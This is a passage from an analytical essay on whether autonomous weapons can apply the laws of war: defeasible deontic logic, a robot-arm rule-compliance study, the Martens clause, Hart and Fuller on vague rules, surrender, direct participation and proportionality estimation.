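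The scheme doesn't require rules that cover every case. If the prover returns no verdict, the robot stops and people decide. This fallback also handles, in principle, the undecidable choice that Englert and colleagues constructed, though the robot would need a time limit, since a search for a proof may never end. Bringsjord and colleagues do insist on an explicit code, and they advise against using robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

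### Exceptions and broken duties

Classical logic handles exceptions badly. Suppose a code permits attacks on enemy convoys and forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. For a convoy that has surrendered, the two rules contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The prover could then "prove" that bombing a nearby hospital is permissible. To prevent this, the drafter would again need a complete list, this time of exceptions to the first rule, limiting it to convoys that have not surrendered, do not carry wounded, and so on.

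Broken duties cause similar trouble. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. He doesn't perform it.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The axiom rules out having both duties, yet all four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. A robot that has just hit an ambulance by mistake is in the same position as Jones. Its designers need a logic it can use to work out what to do next, and Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their method did not yet provide one.

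Defeasible deontic logic handles both problems. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes how this logic combines defeasible rules with two other types. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. A defeater proves nothing itself but can block a defeasible rule. A priority relation settles which of two conflicting rules wins. The hospital rule and its exception might look like this, with ⇒ marking a defeasible rule:

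r1: Hospital(x) ⇒ Forbidden(Attack(x))

r2: Hospital(x), HostileUse(x), WarningIgnored(x) ⇒ Permitted(Attack(x))

Priority: r2 > r1

The drafter can add r2 years after r1 without changing r1. A defeater could block r2 when there is a report that the shots came from the building next door, and the hospital would then keep its protection under r1.

The effect of leaving out a rule depends on whether the rule would have supported an attack or blocked one, so a designer has to check this for each missing rule. Leaving out r2 makes the robot fire less, even though r2 belongs to the law that protects hospitals, while leaving out the defeater makes it fire more.

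Someone also has to choose the priorities. Olson and colleagues, who work on privacy in conversation, derive them from the breadth and order of people's statements. They write that listing all the exceptions to a norm in advance would be difficult, if not impossible, so their system lets people add exceptions as they go. In one example, Karli requires an AI agent to share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records. The later, broader prohibition cancels the earlier duty, and the children lose access. Karli may have intended this, or she may have forgotten about the children. Resolving a military robot's orders this way would rely on the same kind of guess about intent, though for an attack drone it is at least better to err towards the prohibition.

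### What a proof of compliance guarantees

A proof that an attack is permissible shows only that this conclusion follows from the rules and facts in the machine. Those facts may be wrong, the formulas may misstate the law, or someone may have left out a prohibition.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a simulated robot arm broke even very simple rules. The arm pushed a cube across a nine-cell grid towards the opposite side. The centre cell was off-limits unless a sign turned green, which happened after the cube had visited a yellow cell without first crossing the centre. The rules were written in defeasible deontic logic, and the planner discarded any move that it predicted would break them. Over 400 runs, the arm kept the cube out of forbidden territory 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as it did without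 the legal rules, but it still broke them in about a third of runs.

Most of the failures came from perception and prediction. The arm had to work out the cube's position from camera images, and its predictions were off by an average of 3.1 centimetres, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide. When the researchers supplied perfect facts from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube instead raised it to 88.7%. The logic took only about 17 milliseconds per decision.

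The arm also had a fallback duty to leave the centre cell if it had entered illegally. The logic deals with Chisholm's problem in this way, by having a second duty take effect when the robot breaks its first. The fallback duty took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre cell. A weapon with a similar fallback might break off a lawful defence of a village because it had wrongly detected a breach of its first duty.

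Most rules of war are much harder to interpret than "keep out of the centre cell", but even that rule had several faithful readings. It could apply to the middle of the cube or to the whole cube, and to the entire path or only to the places where the cube came to rest. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, compliance with the rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. A certificate that a robot obeys the rule would therefore mean little unless the engineers stated which reading they had used.

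Changing the rules mid-run also caused breaches. In one test, the researchers switched the sign back to white partway through each run and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the sign changed in 152 of 400 runs. In 112 of these it had been there lawfully under a green sign, so the change itself put the arm in breach. In the other 40 it had either already broken the rules or only just entered. The fallback duty moved the cube out by the next step in three quarters of the 152 cases. Rules of engagement also change during operations, so a rule set that people can amend needs instructions for robots that are partway through an act when the rules change.

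### Minimally just weapons

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would encode far less. They call the governor a "maximally-just" design because it tries to reason about everything ethically permissible, including proportionality. Their "minimally-just" weapon has a short list of hard-coded prohibitions. People choose the target in the usual way. If the weapon then detects an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender in the target area, it disobeys the order and switches to a failsafe. Their examples include a missile heading for a Red Cross building and a guided bomb about to hit a railway bridge as a passenger train arrives.

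The asymmetry explains why such a short list might be enough. Here the human order takes the place of the obligation:

Fire = Ordered \ Forbidden

Each prohibition can only prevent attacks that would otherwise have gone ahead. If the list omits schools, the weapon is as dangerous to schools as an ordinary missile is today. The same omission is more serious in the governor, where the machine itself selects the target and a person may never have looked at it.

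Galliott and Scholz answer several objections, including that the enemy might paint red crosses on its ammunition stores. This would be perfidy, the war crime of feigning protected status to gain an advantage, and they suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They add that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect, so a commander who knows about a false red cross can take it into account beforehand. That answer doesn't cover a deception that the enemy sets up an hour before the strike.

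Image recognition can also be fooled. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs with what looked like ordinary wear, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Someone could similarly disguise a red cross, or paint one that only machines could detect. Galliott and Scholz reply that when another team tested a system that first locates the sign in the scene, it recognised the altered signs every time. They accept that this needs more research and propose sharing the code and images openly so that others can find weaknesses.

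They also consider whether better AI will make the minimal design obsolete. In 2018 they thought a maximally just machine was a long way off and that its complexity would introduce fatal errors. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens the first claim more than the second.

A more troubling objection is that the weapon could make its users less careful. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on sophisticated machines may lose their own skill in moral decisions, and a simple veto could have a milder version of the same effect. If planners check targets less carefully because they expect the missile to veto a strike on a hospital, they will order more attacks, and the comparison with today's weapons will no longer hold. A weapon that looks for red crosses and white flags also wouldn't protect most civilians, including the people in Arkin's taxi, because they display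 no protected symbol.

### The Martens clause

The laws of war contain a provision for gaps. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, drafted it to break a deadlock that, according to the ICRC, concerned fighters who would not count as prisoners of war. The clause applies "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued". In cases the treaty does not cover, it keeps people under the protection of principles that come from established usage, the laws of humanity and the public conscience.

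More than a century of further treaties has not made the Martens Clause redundant. Versions of it appear in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and both Additional Protocols of 1977, according to a 2017 ICRC blog post. The states that drafted these texts evidently did not think their written rules were complete.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause requires. In Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, Paulina Rob sorts the main readings. The narrowest is that the clause confirms that customary law continues to bind states alongside the treaties. A programmer could respect this by adding customary rules to the list, which would be longer but still finite. Another reading reverses the Lotus principle, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so a gap in the law would not count as permission. The broadest readings treat humanity and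 public conscience as a separate source of law, which might produce new prohibitions at any time.

If the reversed Lotus reading of the Martens Clause is right, a robot that treats an attack as lawful because no listed prohibition blocks it has been programmed with a mistaken theory of the law, however long its list. On the broadest readings, no list could be complete. A programmer couldn't solve the problem by adding the clause as one more prohibition, because no sensor can detect what the public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch argues that governments should judge fully autonomous weapons as a class under the clause. People would then apply the clause before fielding the weapons, and the weapons wouldn't have to apply it themselves.

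The clause means that somebody has to be responsible for the cases the rules leave out. It does not show that every robot needs a complete code, since human soldiers have always fought without one. *Law at the Speed of AI* allows for omitted cases by putting only part of the law in code and leaving standards such as reasonableness in ordinary language. A drafter can attach a coded clause to a standard without restating the standard in code. For example, an instruction to act "as a good agent" might come with a coded rule that a shopping agent must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers.

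The drafter can also have a person or an AI model check each proposed act against the wording of the standard, even if the act passes the coded rule. If the act seems to breach the standard, it can go to a responsible person. This protects the convoy with the white flags better than "when in doubt, do not fire", because the second check happens even when the coded rules detect no problem. The design also uses the asymmetry, since a machine-learning component may turn an approval into a refusal or a request for advice, but never a refusal into an approval. The proposal covers defence in general and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Those weapons would test it hardest, because a weapon that has lost contact with its commander cannot get advice from a person.

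## Vague words and conflicting rules in the laws of war

Even a short rule set for a robot contains words such as "surrendered" or "combatant", and the robot needs some way to connect those words to what its sensors detect. To be complete in application, the rule set would need a mechanical test for each of them. Decades before anyone proposed an ethical robot, legal philosophers were debating whether any law can meet that standard, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

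### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, but that it also has a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle those cases, because someone first has to decide whether to call the thing a vehicle.

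An obvious remedy is a second rule that defines the word:

Vehicle(x) → Forbidden(Enter(x))

Wheels(x) and Motor(x) → Vehicle(x)

The definition does not ban bicycles, but it does ban electric toy cars and, though nobody intended this, electric wheelchairs. Somebody also still has to decide what counts as a motor. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that rules of interpretation can reduce such doubts but never remove them, because those rules also use general words that need interpreting. If applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever apply one.

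The regress doesn't prevent a robot from applying rules, because a program's chain of definitions ends in a sensor reading or a classifier's output, and the machine then acts. But no rule justifies that last step. Whoever sets the certainty thresholds in Arkin's governor has to use judgement instead, before the mission and without seeing the particular case.

Hart thought lawmakers could not avoid the problem because they don't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine. If the world had only a finite number of features, and we knew them all, "mechanical" jurisprudence would be possible. A robot's perception software does have a finite list of labels. With 30 yes-or-no labels there are about a billion combinations, and a program can assign an answer to each. But such a program ignores any facts the labels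 leave out, and it doesn't supply the decisions that lawmakers haven't made. For example, the states that agreed to protect surrendering soldiers in 1977 had not considered what an attacker must do when a man raises his hands to a drone that cannot take prisoners.

Some legal words, unlike "vehicle", have no clear core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) gives the example of a law that told drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". Even a word that seems perfectly precise can become vague when something unforeseen happens. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann originally used "open texture" to mean this, although many lawyers now use the term for vagueness in general. J. L. Austin gave the example of a bird that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A designer can reduce ordinary vagueness by drafting more carefully, but no amount of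 drafting or testing can rule out unforeseen cases like this one.

### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent at Harvard, argued that even the easy cases do not depend on the meaning of a word. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) uses the example of a working army truck that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller thought an ordinary car seems an easy case only because it would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that was quiet or safety.

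He added the example of a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sits upright and snores gently. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, although the law was meant to stop people from doing what the second man did.

Both examples have military counterparts. Many towns display an old tank on a plinth. A good image classifier would label it a tank, and a weapon ordered to engage tanks would treat it as a target. But Additional Protocol I limits military objectives to objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, and the monument meets neither condition. In the second case, two soldiers lie motionless in a trench, one asleep and the other unconscious from a wound. On the usual reading of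 the law, an enemy may attack the sleeping soldier but not the wounded one, so a test based only on whether a soldier is lying still would misclassify one of them.

How much this matters depends on whether a legal system has to correct such results. Fuller thought that reading rules by their purpose was part of what makes them law. Hart later conceded that a legal system may use purpose to identify the clear cases, but not that it must. Schauer defends literal application more strongly than Hart does. He thinks we sometimes have to accept a bad result because otherwise judges, bureaucrats or police officers could rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better.

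That trade-off is reasonable for a park, but for a weapon it depends on the rule. If a robot reads "do not attack hospitals" literally, the attacker loses some opportunities to strike. If it reads "engage tanks" literally, it could kill the schoolchildren posing for a photograph in front of the tank monument.

### Principles that have weight

Ronald Dworkin made a different objection to treating law as a set of rules. In a 1967 article he argued that law also contains principles. A rule settles the matter whenever it applies, but a principle has weight and can count in favour of a decision without settling it.

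His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The will was valid and the statute had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

Designers can use defeasible logic to write exceptions and record that one rule overrides another, but Dworkin's principles have no fixed ranking. Military necessity and humanity both shape the laws of war, yet no attack would be lawful if humanity always took priority, and any militarily useful act would be allowed if necessity did. The principle from *Riggs* raises the same difficulty. A commander who stores ammunition under an apartment building profits from his own wrong if the residents' presence deters an attack, so a programmer who gave the principle top priority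 would tell the robot to disregard the residents. But under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians.

Hart replied that if a principle can defeat a rule, rules aren't all-or-nothing either. That blurs Dworkin's line between the two, though it makes a programmer's job no easier. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any rules?*, defends the more limited point that law can be a system of rules even when people disagree widely and deeply about its content. If he is right, lawyers' disputes about the laws of war do not prove that there are no rules to encode. The programmer still has to choose a side in each dispute. (The duty that most obviously requires weighing is proportionality, which raises problems of its own.)

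### Taking a direct part in hostilities

Distinction looks simple when armies wear uniforms but becomes difficult when civilians fight, because they lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that the person is one.

The ICRC tried to define "direct part" through an expert process that ran from 2003 to 2008. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the organisation's resulting interpretation. About forty specialists, including military officers, government lawyers and academics, took part in a personal capacity, according to Schmitt, an American law professor who wrote a critical analysis of the guidance.

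Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests. The first, the threshold of harm, requires the act to be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects protected from attack. The second, direct causation, requires the act to cause the harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation, as Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains. The third, which Schmitt (2010) lists as "belligerent nexus", requires the act to be designed to help one side by harming the other.

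The table applies the tests to four acts and adds what a drone's camera might show.

| Act | Enough harm | One step | Belligerent nexus | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at a patrol for a rebel group | Yes | Yes | Yes | A man firing a rifle |
| Phoning in the patrol's position during a mortar attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | A man on the phone |
| Building bombs for others to use at some later date | Yes | No | Yes | A man at a workbench |
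| Robbing an army fuel truck to sell the fuel | Yes | Yes | No | An armed man beside a fuel truck |

The guidance gives lawyers a structured way to argue, which improves on the treaty phrase alone, but it helps a machine much less. The man on the phone has lost his protection, yet he looks like anyone else on a phone. The robber is still protected, although soldiers may defend themselves against him, and his motive separates him from a guerrilla.

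The guidance did not end the disagreement either. It doesn't change binding law, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. A reader who weighs all the circumstances, as Krebsbach's title suggests, could decide that the bomb-maker is a lawful target even though his work causes harm in more than one step. Two robots programmed with these different readings might watch the same workshop and reach opposite conclusions, even if neither had a fault in its code.

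Krebsbach explains that, under the guidance, someone who takes on a "continuous combat function" in an organised armed group also forfeits civilian status and in effect becomes a combatant. This depends on the person's role over weeks or months, so a single image of them eating dinner would not distinguish them from a civilian doing the same.

### Tests that err on one side

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood suggests a way to avoid most of these questions. He accepts that an autonomous weapon will usually be unable to tell fighters from civilians while nobody is fighting, and notes that soldiers can't either. In such situations, distinction often requires soldiers to hold fire until someone acts violently. A machine could check whether a person is pointing a weapon at friendly troops or protected people, and treat everyone else as a civilian. It would miss many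 lookouts and people laying roadside bombs.

The proposal changes what a test has to achieve. Let Lawful be the set of people whom the law permits a weapon to attack, and Test the set that the machine's test picks out. Completeness in application requires the two to match:

Test = Lawful

A weapon that holds fire by default needs only a test that never picks out anyone else:

Test ⊆ Lawful

When a word protects people, any error in its definition has to make it too broad. A test for surrender should cover everyone who has surrendered, even if it also covers some people who haven't. A designer can therefore define "direct participation" too narrowly and "surrender" too broadly, without settling the disputed cases. The robot would not attack the bomb-maker, whichever reading of the law is correct.

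This is a good answer to ordinary vagueness, but it doesn't guarantee that the narrow test always complies with the law. A shopkeeper who points a rifle at soldiers he has mistaken for looters meets Wood's test, but he is not trying to help either side in the war. Wood claims only that such a test is unlikely to pick out protected people. That likelihood depends on the place, since in a failed state many civilians carry rifles for their own protection.

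### Surrender and wounds

The rules on surrender suit a machine better than critics often suppose. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is out of combat if he is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or cannot defend himself because wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise incapacitated. In each case he must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

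Critics object that recognising surrender requires reading minds. Wood replies that the person surrendering must make the intention clear, and that there are recognised signals for doing so. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or hoist a white flag, while aircraft waggle their wings and ships lower their flags. He reports that machines can recognise patterns such as raised hands, and that some autonomous platforms already do.

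Hart's account of rules helps to explain why this works. He noted that a society can make an easily recognised sign important by convention, as it does when it prescribes one side of the road for driving. The white flag is a sign that its users have agreed will stand for an intention they can't see, so no one has to judge what a frightened man intends.

A wounded soldier may give no signal that he is out of combat. The treaty protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of combat, so an attacker's sincere belief that someone is still fighting is not enough. Wood points out that what someone should recognise depends on the information available. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear the men in front of him, while the pilot of a fast jet usually can't tell whether the first pass left anyone wounded. The pilot's legal duty is therefore less demanding, and Wood would treat weapons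 with limited sensors the same way.

If poor sensors reduce what a weapon's user should recognise, an army could lighten its duties by buying cheaper cameras. The treaty limits this by requiring attackers to choose their weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, but that requirement does not cover wounded soldiers. Wood answers that commanders must consider a weapon's limits when deciding where to send it. This is sensible, but it means the commander has to make the hard judgement that the sensor cannot support.

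### Schieman's three difficulties

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2022) that following the law is harder than enthusiasts for autonomous weapons think. He identifies three difficulties: the law contains different kinds of rules, its words vary in meaning, and its rules have to be reconciled with one another.

Schieman calls computer commands maximally concrete. Anyone who understands "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" knows how to carry it out. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations but specifies no movement. Laws range from abstract to concrete, and some permit actions while others require or forbid them. Soldiers sense these differences without being able to define them, but a programmer has to represent them explicitly. This seems the least serious of the difficulties Schieman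 raises, because existing logics can represent permissions, duties and bans. The remaining work is to derive concrete rules from the abstract ones, and people can do much of it in advance.

His main example of varying meaning is the duty, in naval and air operations, to "take all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on what counts as reasonable, this rule can be very strict or require almost nothing. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, which differ between communities. One-sided tests help less here because a designer who kept demanding more precautions would eventually have a weapon that never attacked, and "reasonable" implies that the attacker need not take that many.

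Schieman argues that nobody can apply a law in isolation, and gives the example of Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read it as a ban on assassination in wartime. In a 1956 manual, the US Army also read it as a ban on putting a price on an enemy's head or offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". None of these bans is spelled out in the article, so a machine that read only the article would not find them, and one that relied on an old manual might miss later changes of interpretation.

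The example is a weaker objection to rule-based robots than it looks. Lawyers could enter the ban on assassination as a separate rule, as the army manual did. Nobody proposes to give a robot only the Hague Regulations and leave it to work out the rest. The lawyers would still have to decide whether a strike on a named general counts as assassination, but they could do so before the robot left its base.

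Schieman's example of unmarked vehicles is harder to answer. The First Geneva Convention establishes the red cross and red crescent as signs that protect medical staff and vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be used for lifesaving care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle. The soldiers could argue that an unmarked van carrying wounded people was not a prohibited target, but the convention's purpose was to help the wounded.

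A theorem prover would find no contradiction between these rules, because one protects marked vehicles, the other permits attacks on certain unmarked ones, and no vehicle is both marked and unmarked. The conflict is between the permission and the reason for the protection, so only someone who considers what the emblem is for would notice it. Fuller's truck raises the same problem, though the literal reading there was merely silly. Another rule may help, since the wounded men are themselves out of combat if they can't fight, but to apply it the robot would have to detect them inside the van.

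Schieman doesn't think these problems are insoluble. He says that machines might overcome them sooner than anyone expects, and much of his evidence concerns what a machine would need in order to understand the law. (He also considers whether a machine could comply without understanding, and remains doubtful.)

### The case for rigid rules

Some writers see the rigidity of the laws of war as a strength, where critics see a weakness. The philosopher Henry Shue argues in *Laws of war, morality, and international politics* that the laws are rigid by design, because combat is no place for moral reflection. A soldier under fire needs a rule he can apply at once. If he may make an exception whenever the moral reasons seem strong enough, fear and anger will often make them seem so.

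David Luban argues in *Just War Theory and the Laws of War as Nonidentical Twins* that law must draw sharp lines where the world has none. Additional Protocol I, for instance, bars the recruitment of children under fifteen. A child changes little on his fifteenth birthday, but without a fixed age every recruiter would apply his own idea of maturity. On this view, a legal line is not flawed merely because it separates two cases that are morally almost alike.

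Shue's argument counts against the critics' demand that a robot weigh principles or notice when a rule defeats its own purpose, because soldiers aren't supposed to do much of that under the law either. Luban's counts against their complaint that any definition would be arbitrary. Together, these arguments make it seem much more plausible that a machine could apply the laws of war than Dworkin's account does.

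A rule that allows no exceptions can still be vague. "Never attack civilians" is an example, because people can disagree about who is a civilian. A precise rule can also be hard for a machine to apply, since precision helps only when the machine can detect what the rule refers to. "Under fifteen" is far more precise than "child", but a machine with a camera is more likely to recognise a child than to determine whether someone is under fifteen.

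Shue's reason for rigid rules also fits soldiers better than robots, which feel neither fear nor anger. The better reason for giving a robot rigid rules is that people may not want to trust it with the power to make exceptions, which is the reason Schauer gives for officials.

Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) that the rule of law requires us to automate law, including the law of war, as far as we can. Ideally, he says, people live under principles applied impartially, but human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can work at leisure and have others check their work for bias. If an outside power fears that its allies in a civil war would use donated weapons for revenge, he suggests, it might do better to send autonomous weapons it has programmed itself.

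MacIntosh recognises that this may assume a "rote" conception of law, as clear rules literally applied. On the rival "deliberation" conception, law is a continuing argument about ambiguous rules. He thinks machines could cope with that too. He imagines a machine that picks at random among the interpretations the parties put forward, searches past decisions for premises that support it, and tries another interpretation if it finds none. He argues that the verdict would be "good enough", since lawyers could defend several readings anyway, and that law is never more than good enough.

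Random choice is hard to reconcile with the impartiality that MacIntosh set out to protect. The machine might treat two identical convoys differently because it picked a different reading of the law at random each time. Its owners could make it repeat its first choice in later cases, but that choice would still have been arbitrary. Rough justice seems acceptable for parking fines, one of his examples, but it is harder to accept when an error kills someone.

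MacIntosh's argument about the division of labour is stronger. No judge, detective or corporal has to master the whole of law and morality, which supports Lin and colleagues' case for giving a robot with a narrow task only the rules it needs. But MacIntosh also admits that part of understanding law is knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that there is always another law specifying when. A robot that obeyed blindly would lack this understanding. Shue could reply that soldiers in combat should rarely try to break the law.

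### What distinction asks of a weapon

Wood's more basic reply to the critics is that the rule of distinction never required weapons themselves to tell military targets from civilian ones. A bomb can't do this, and nobody thinks that makes every bomb unlawful. The rule applies to the people who launch an attack, who must direct it at a specific military objective and must not use a weapon that they can't direct at one.

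Wood tests this on an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, and he stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that if the alternative is the bomb, the duty to minimise civilian harm requires it.

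The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. Wood answers that the drone isn't an agent, so it doesn't attack anybody in the legal sense. In his view, it executes a process, and the person who launched it was attacking the command centre. Wood acknowledges that his central legal claim is controversial.

The example is persuasive largely because the whole building was already a lawful target. If an attacker sends the same drone into a market to look for fighters, he has not directed it at a single objective, and there is no lawful bombing to which the harm from its mistakes can be favorably compared. Additional Protocol I already forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The wider the area a weapon searches, the less its user has distinguished lawful targets from unlawful ones before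 launch, and the more the outcome depends on the weapon's own tests. Wood's reading therefore removes the need for complete rules in a weapon sent to a known target, but only reduces it for a weapon that searches for its targets.

### Words that states could fix

States could agree on mechanical tests for some of these words. The table gives possible tests, none of which is current law, and the cases each would get wrong.

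| Word or phrase | Possible test | Cases it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical vehicle | Displays a red cross or red crescent | Unmarked vans carrying wounded; ammunition trucks with a false emblem |
| Surrender | White flag, or empty raised hands | A man whose injuries stop him raising his arms; a fighter who is pretending |
| Tank as a military objective | Recognised type with a warm engine, inside a battle zone | A tank waiting in ambush with its engine cold; a captured tank that civilians are towing away |
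| Direct participation | Aiming or firing a weapon at troops or civilians | Lookouts and bomb-layers; the shopkeeper with a rifle |
| Incapacitated by wounds | No movement for a set time and no weapon within reach | A soldier who is asleep; a dying man who is still moving |

The tests for medical vehicles and surrender are the most promising because they rely on signs that people display on purpose. The test for wounds is the least promising because it uses movement as a proxy for the ability to fight. Designers could add conditions to any of these tests, but each new condition would also be a general description that some future case fits badly.

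Hart warned that freezing a word's meaning in this way settles issues "in advance, but also in the dark". This has happened in the laws of war. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, to spare soldiers needless suffering. A machine could easily apply this rule. But in the First World War, pilots fired much lighter explosive bullets at airships. Armed forces still use small explosive rounds against aircraft and vehicles, and lawyers now generally interpret the ban according to its purpose, as covering bullets meant to explode inside a person. A robot that checked the weight would have followed the text and refused to fire the pilots' bullets at an airship.

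There is no general test for "reasonable precautions", but Hart described how legislatures handle similar phrases. They require an industry to provide a "safe system" of work, and an agency that knows the industry then specifies what counts as one. A military command could likewise write a checklist for one weapon on one kind of mission, specifying how recent the images must be and how long the weapon must watch before it fires. The robot could apply the checklist without judgement, but someone would have to revise it whenever conditions changed, because watching a road for ten minutes may be enough on an ordinary day but far too little when a village starts to evacuate.

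## Whether proportionality can be calculated

Armed forces already plan air strikes with tables, software and casualty figures, so some of the work that proportionality requires must be calculable. A military command can specify how long a weapon must watch a road before it fires, but a similar instruction for proportionality would have to specify how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers note in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that critics often cite proportionality, along with distinction, as a rule that no machine could apply.

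### What the rule compares

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause "incidental loss of civilian life ...", or a combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule covers only harm incidental to an attack on a military objective, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains. An army that bombs a market to kill the shoppers violates the rule of distinction, and no military advantage could make the attack lawful.

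Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Planners can count deaths, injuries and ruined houses, but to add them up they would have to decide how many houses equal a life. Military advantage might be a captured hill, a week's delay to an enemy offensive, or an enemy general who can no longer give orders. A programmer could convert everything into points, but whoever set the conversion rates would already have decided most of the hard cases.

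Civilian harm and military advantage could both be measured in lives. In a comment published with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer recommends expressing the advantage as lives saved wherever possible. This works for a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, but much less well for a bridge whose loss may or may not shorten the war. It also requires deciding whose lives count, and the ICRC devoted part of an expert meeting to whether the safety of the attacker's own forces is relevant to proportionality.

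Even when harm and advantage are measured in a common unit, the harm can be greater than the advantage without being "excessive". If someone scored the harm at 11 and the advantage at 10, few lawyers would call the harm excessive. Kremnitzer would prefer a stricter rule, under which the advantage must significantly outweigh the harm. A programmer who wrote "Harm < Advantage" would therefore be implementing neither the treaty's rule nor Kremnitzer's.

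The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attacker could foresee. A pilot who bombs a warehouse that every available source shows to be empty has not carried out a disproportionate attack, even if thirty people turn out to be hiding in the cellar. If a commander expects thirty deaths for a trivial gain, the attack is disproportionate even if the bomb fails to explode. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) states that investigators may consider only the information available at the time, and tests whether knowing the outcome sways people's judgement anyway. A machine has an advantage here because it can store its forecast before it fires, for investigators to read afterwards.

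### Predicting the harm

Armed forces forecast civilian harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set official policy for it. In France, the defence ministry's legal affairs directorate validated a similar document, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

In the American method, planners start from a weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which it may harm people or buildings other than the target. If no civilian building lies inside the radius, the expected harm is low. If one does, planners try a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle of approach. They estimate casualties only if the building is still in danger, and base the estimate on how many people are likely to be inside at that hour.

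Suppose, as a simplified example, that 40 people sleep in an apartment building and the blast would reach a quarter of it. The estimate for a night attack is 40 × 0.25 = 10 casualties. If only 12 people are home at midday, the estimate falls to 3, which gives the planners a reason to attack by day. US planners still learn to work this way. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) lists a casualty estimation worksheet and tables of effects radii among the training materials.

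A machine could do all of this, but the data would be the weak point. A population table doesn't include the taxi that has just parked outside or the cousins who moved in last week after fleeing another town. Defense Daily has reported the argument that recalibrating the US method could correct estimates that are systematically too low and give commanders more freedom where the estimates are too high.

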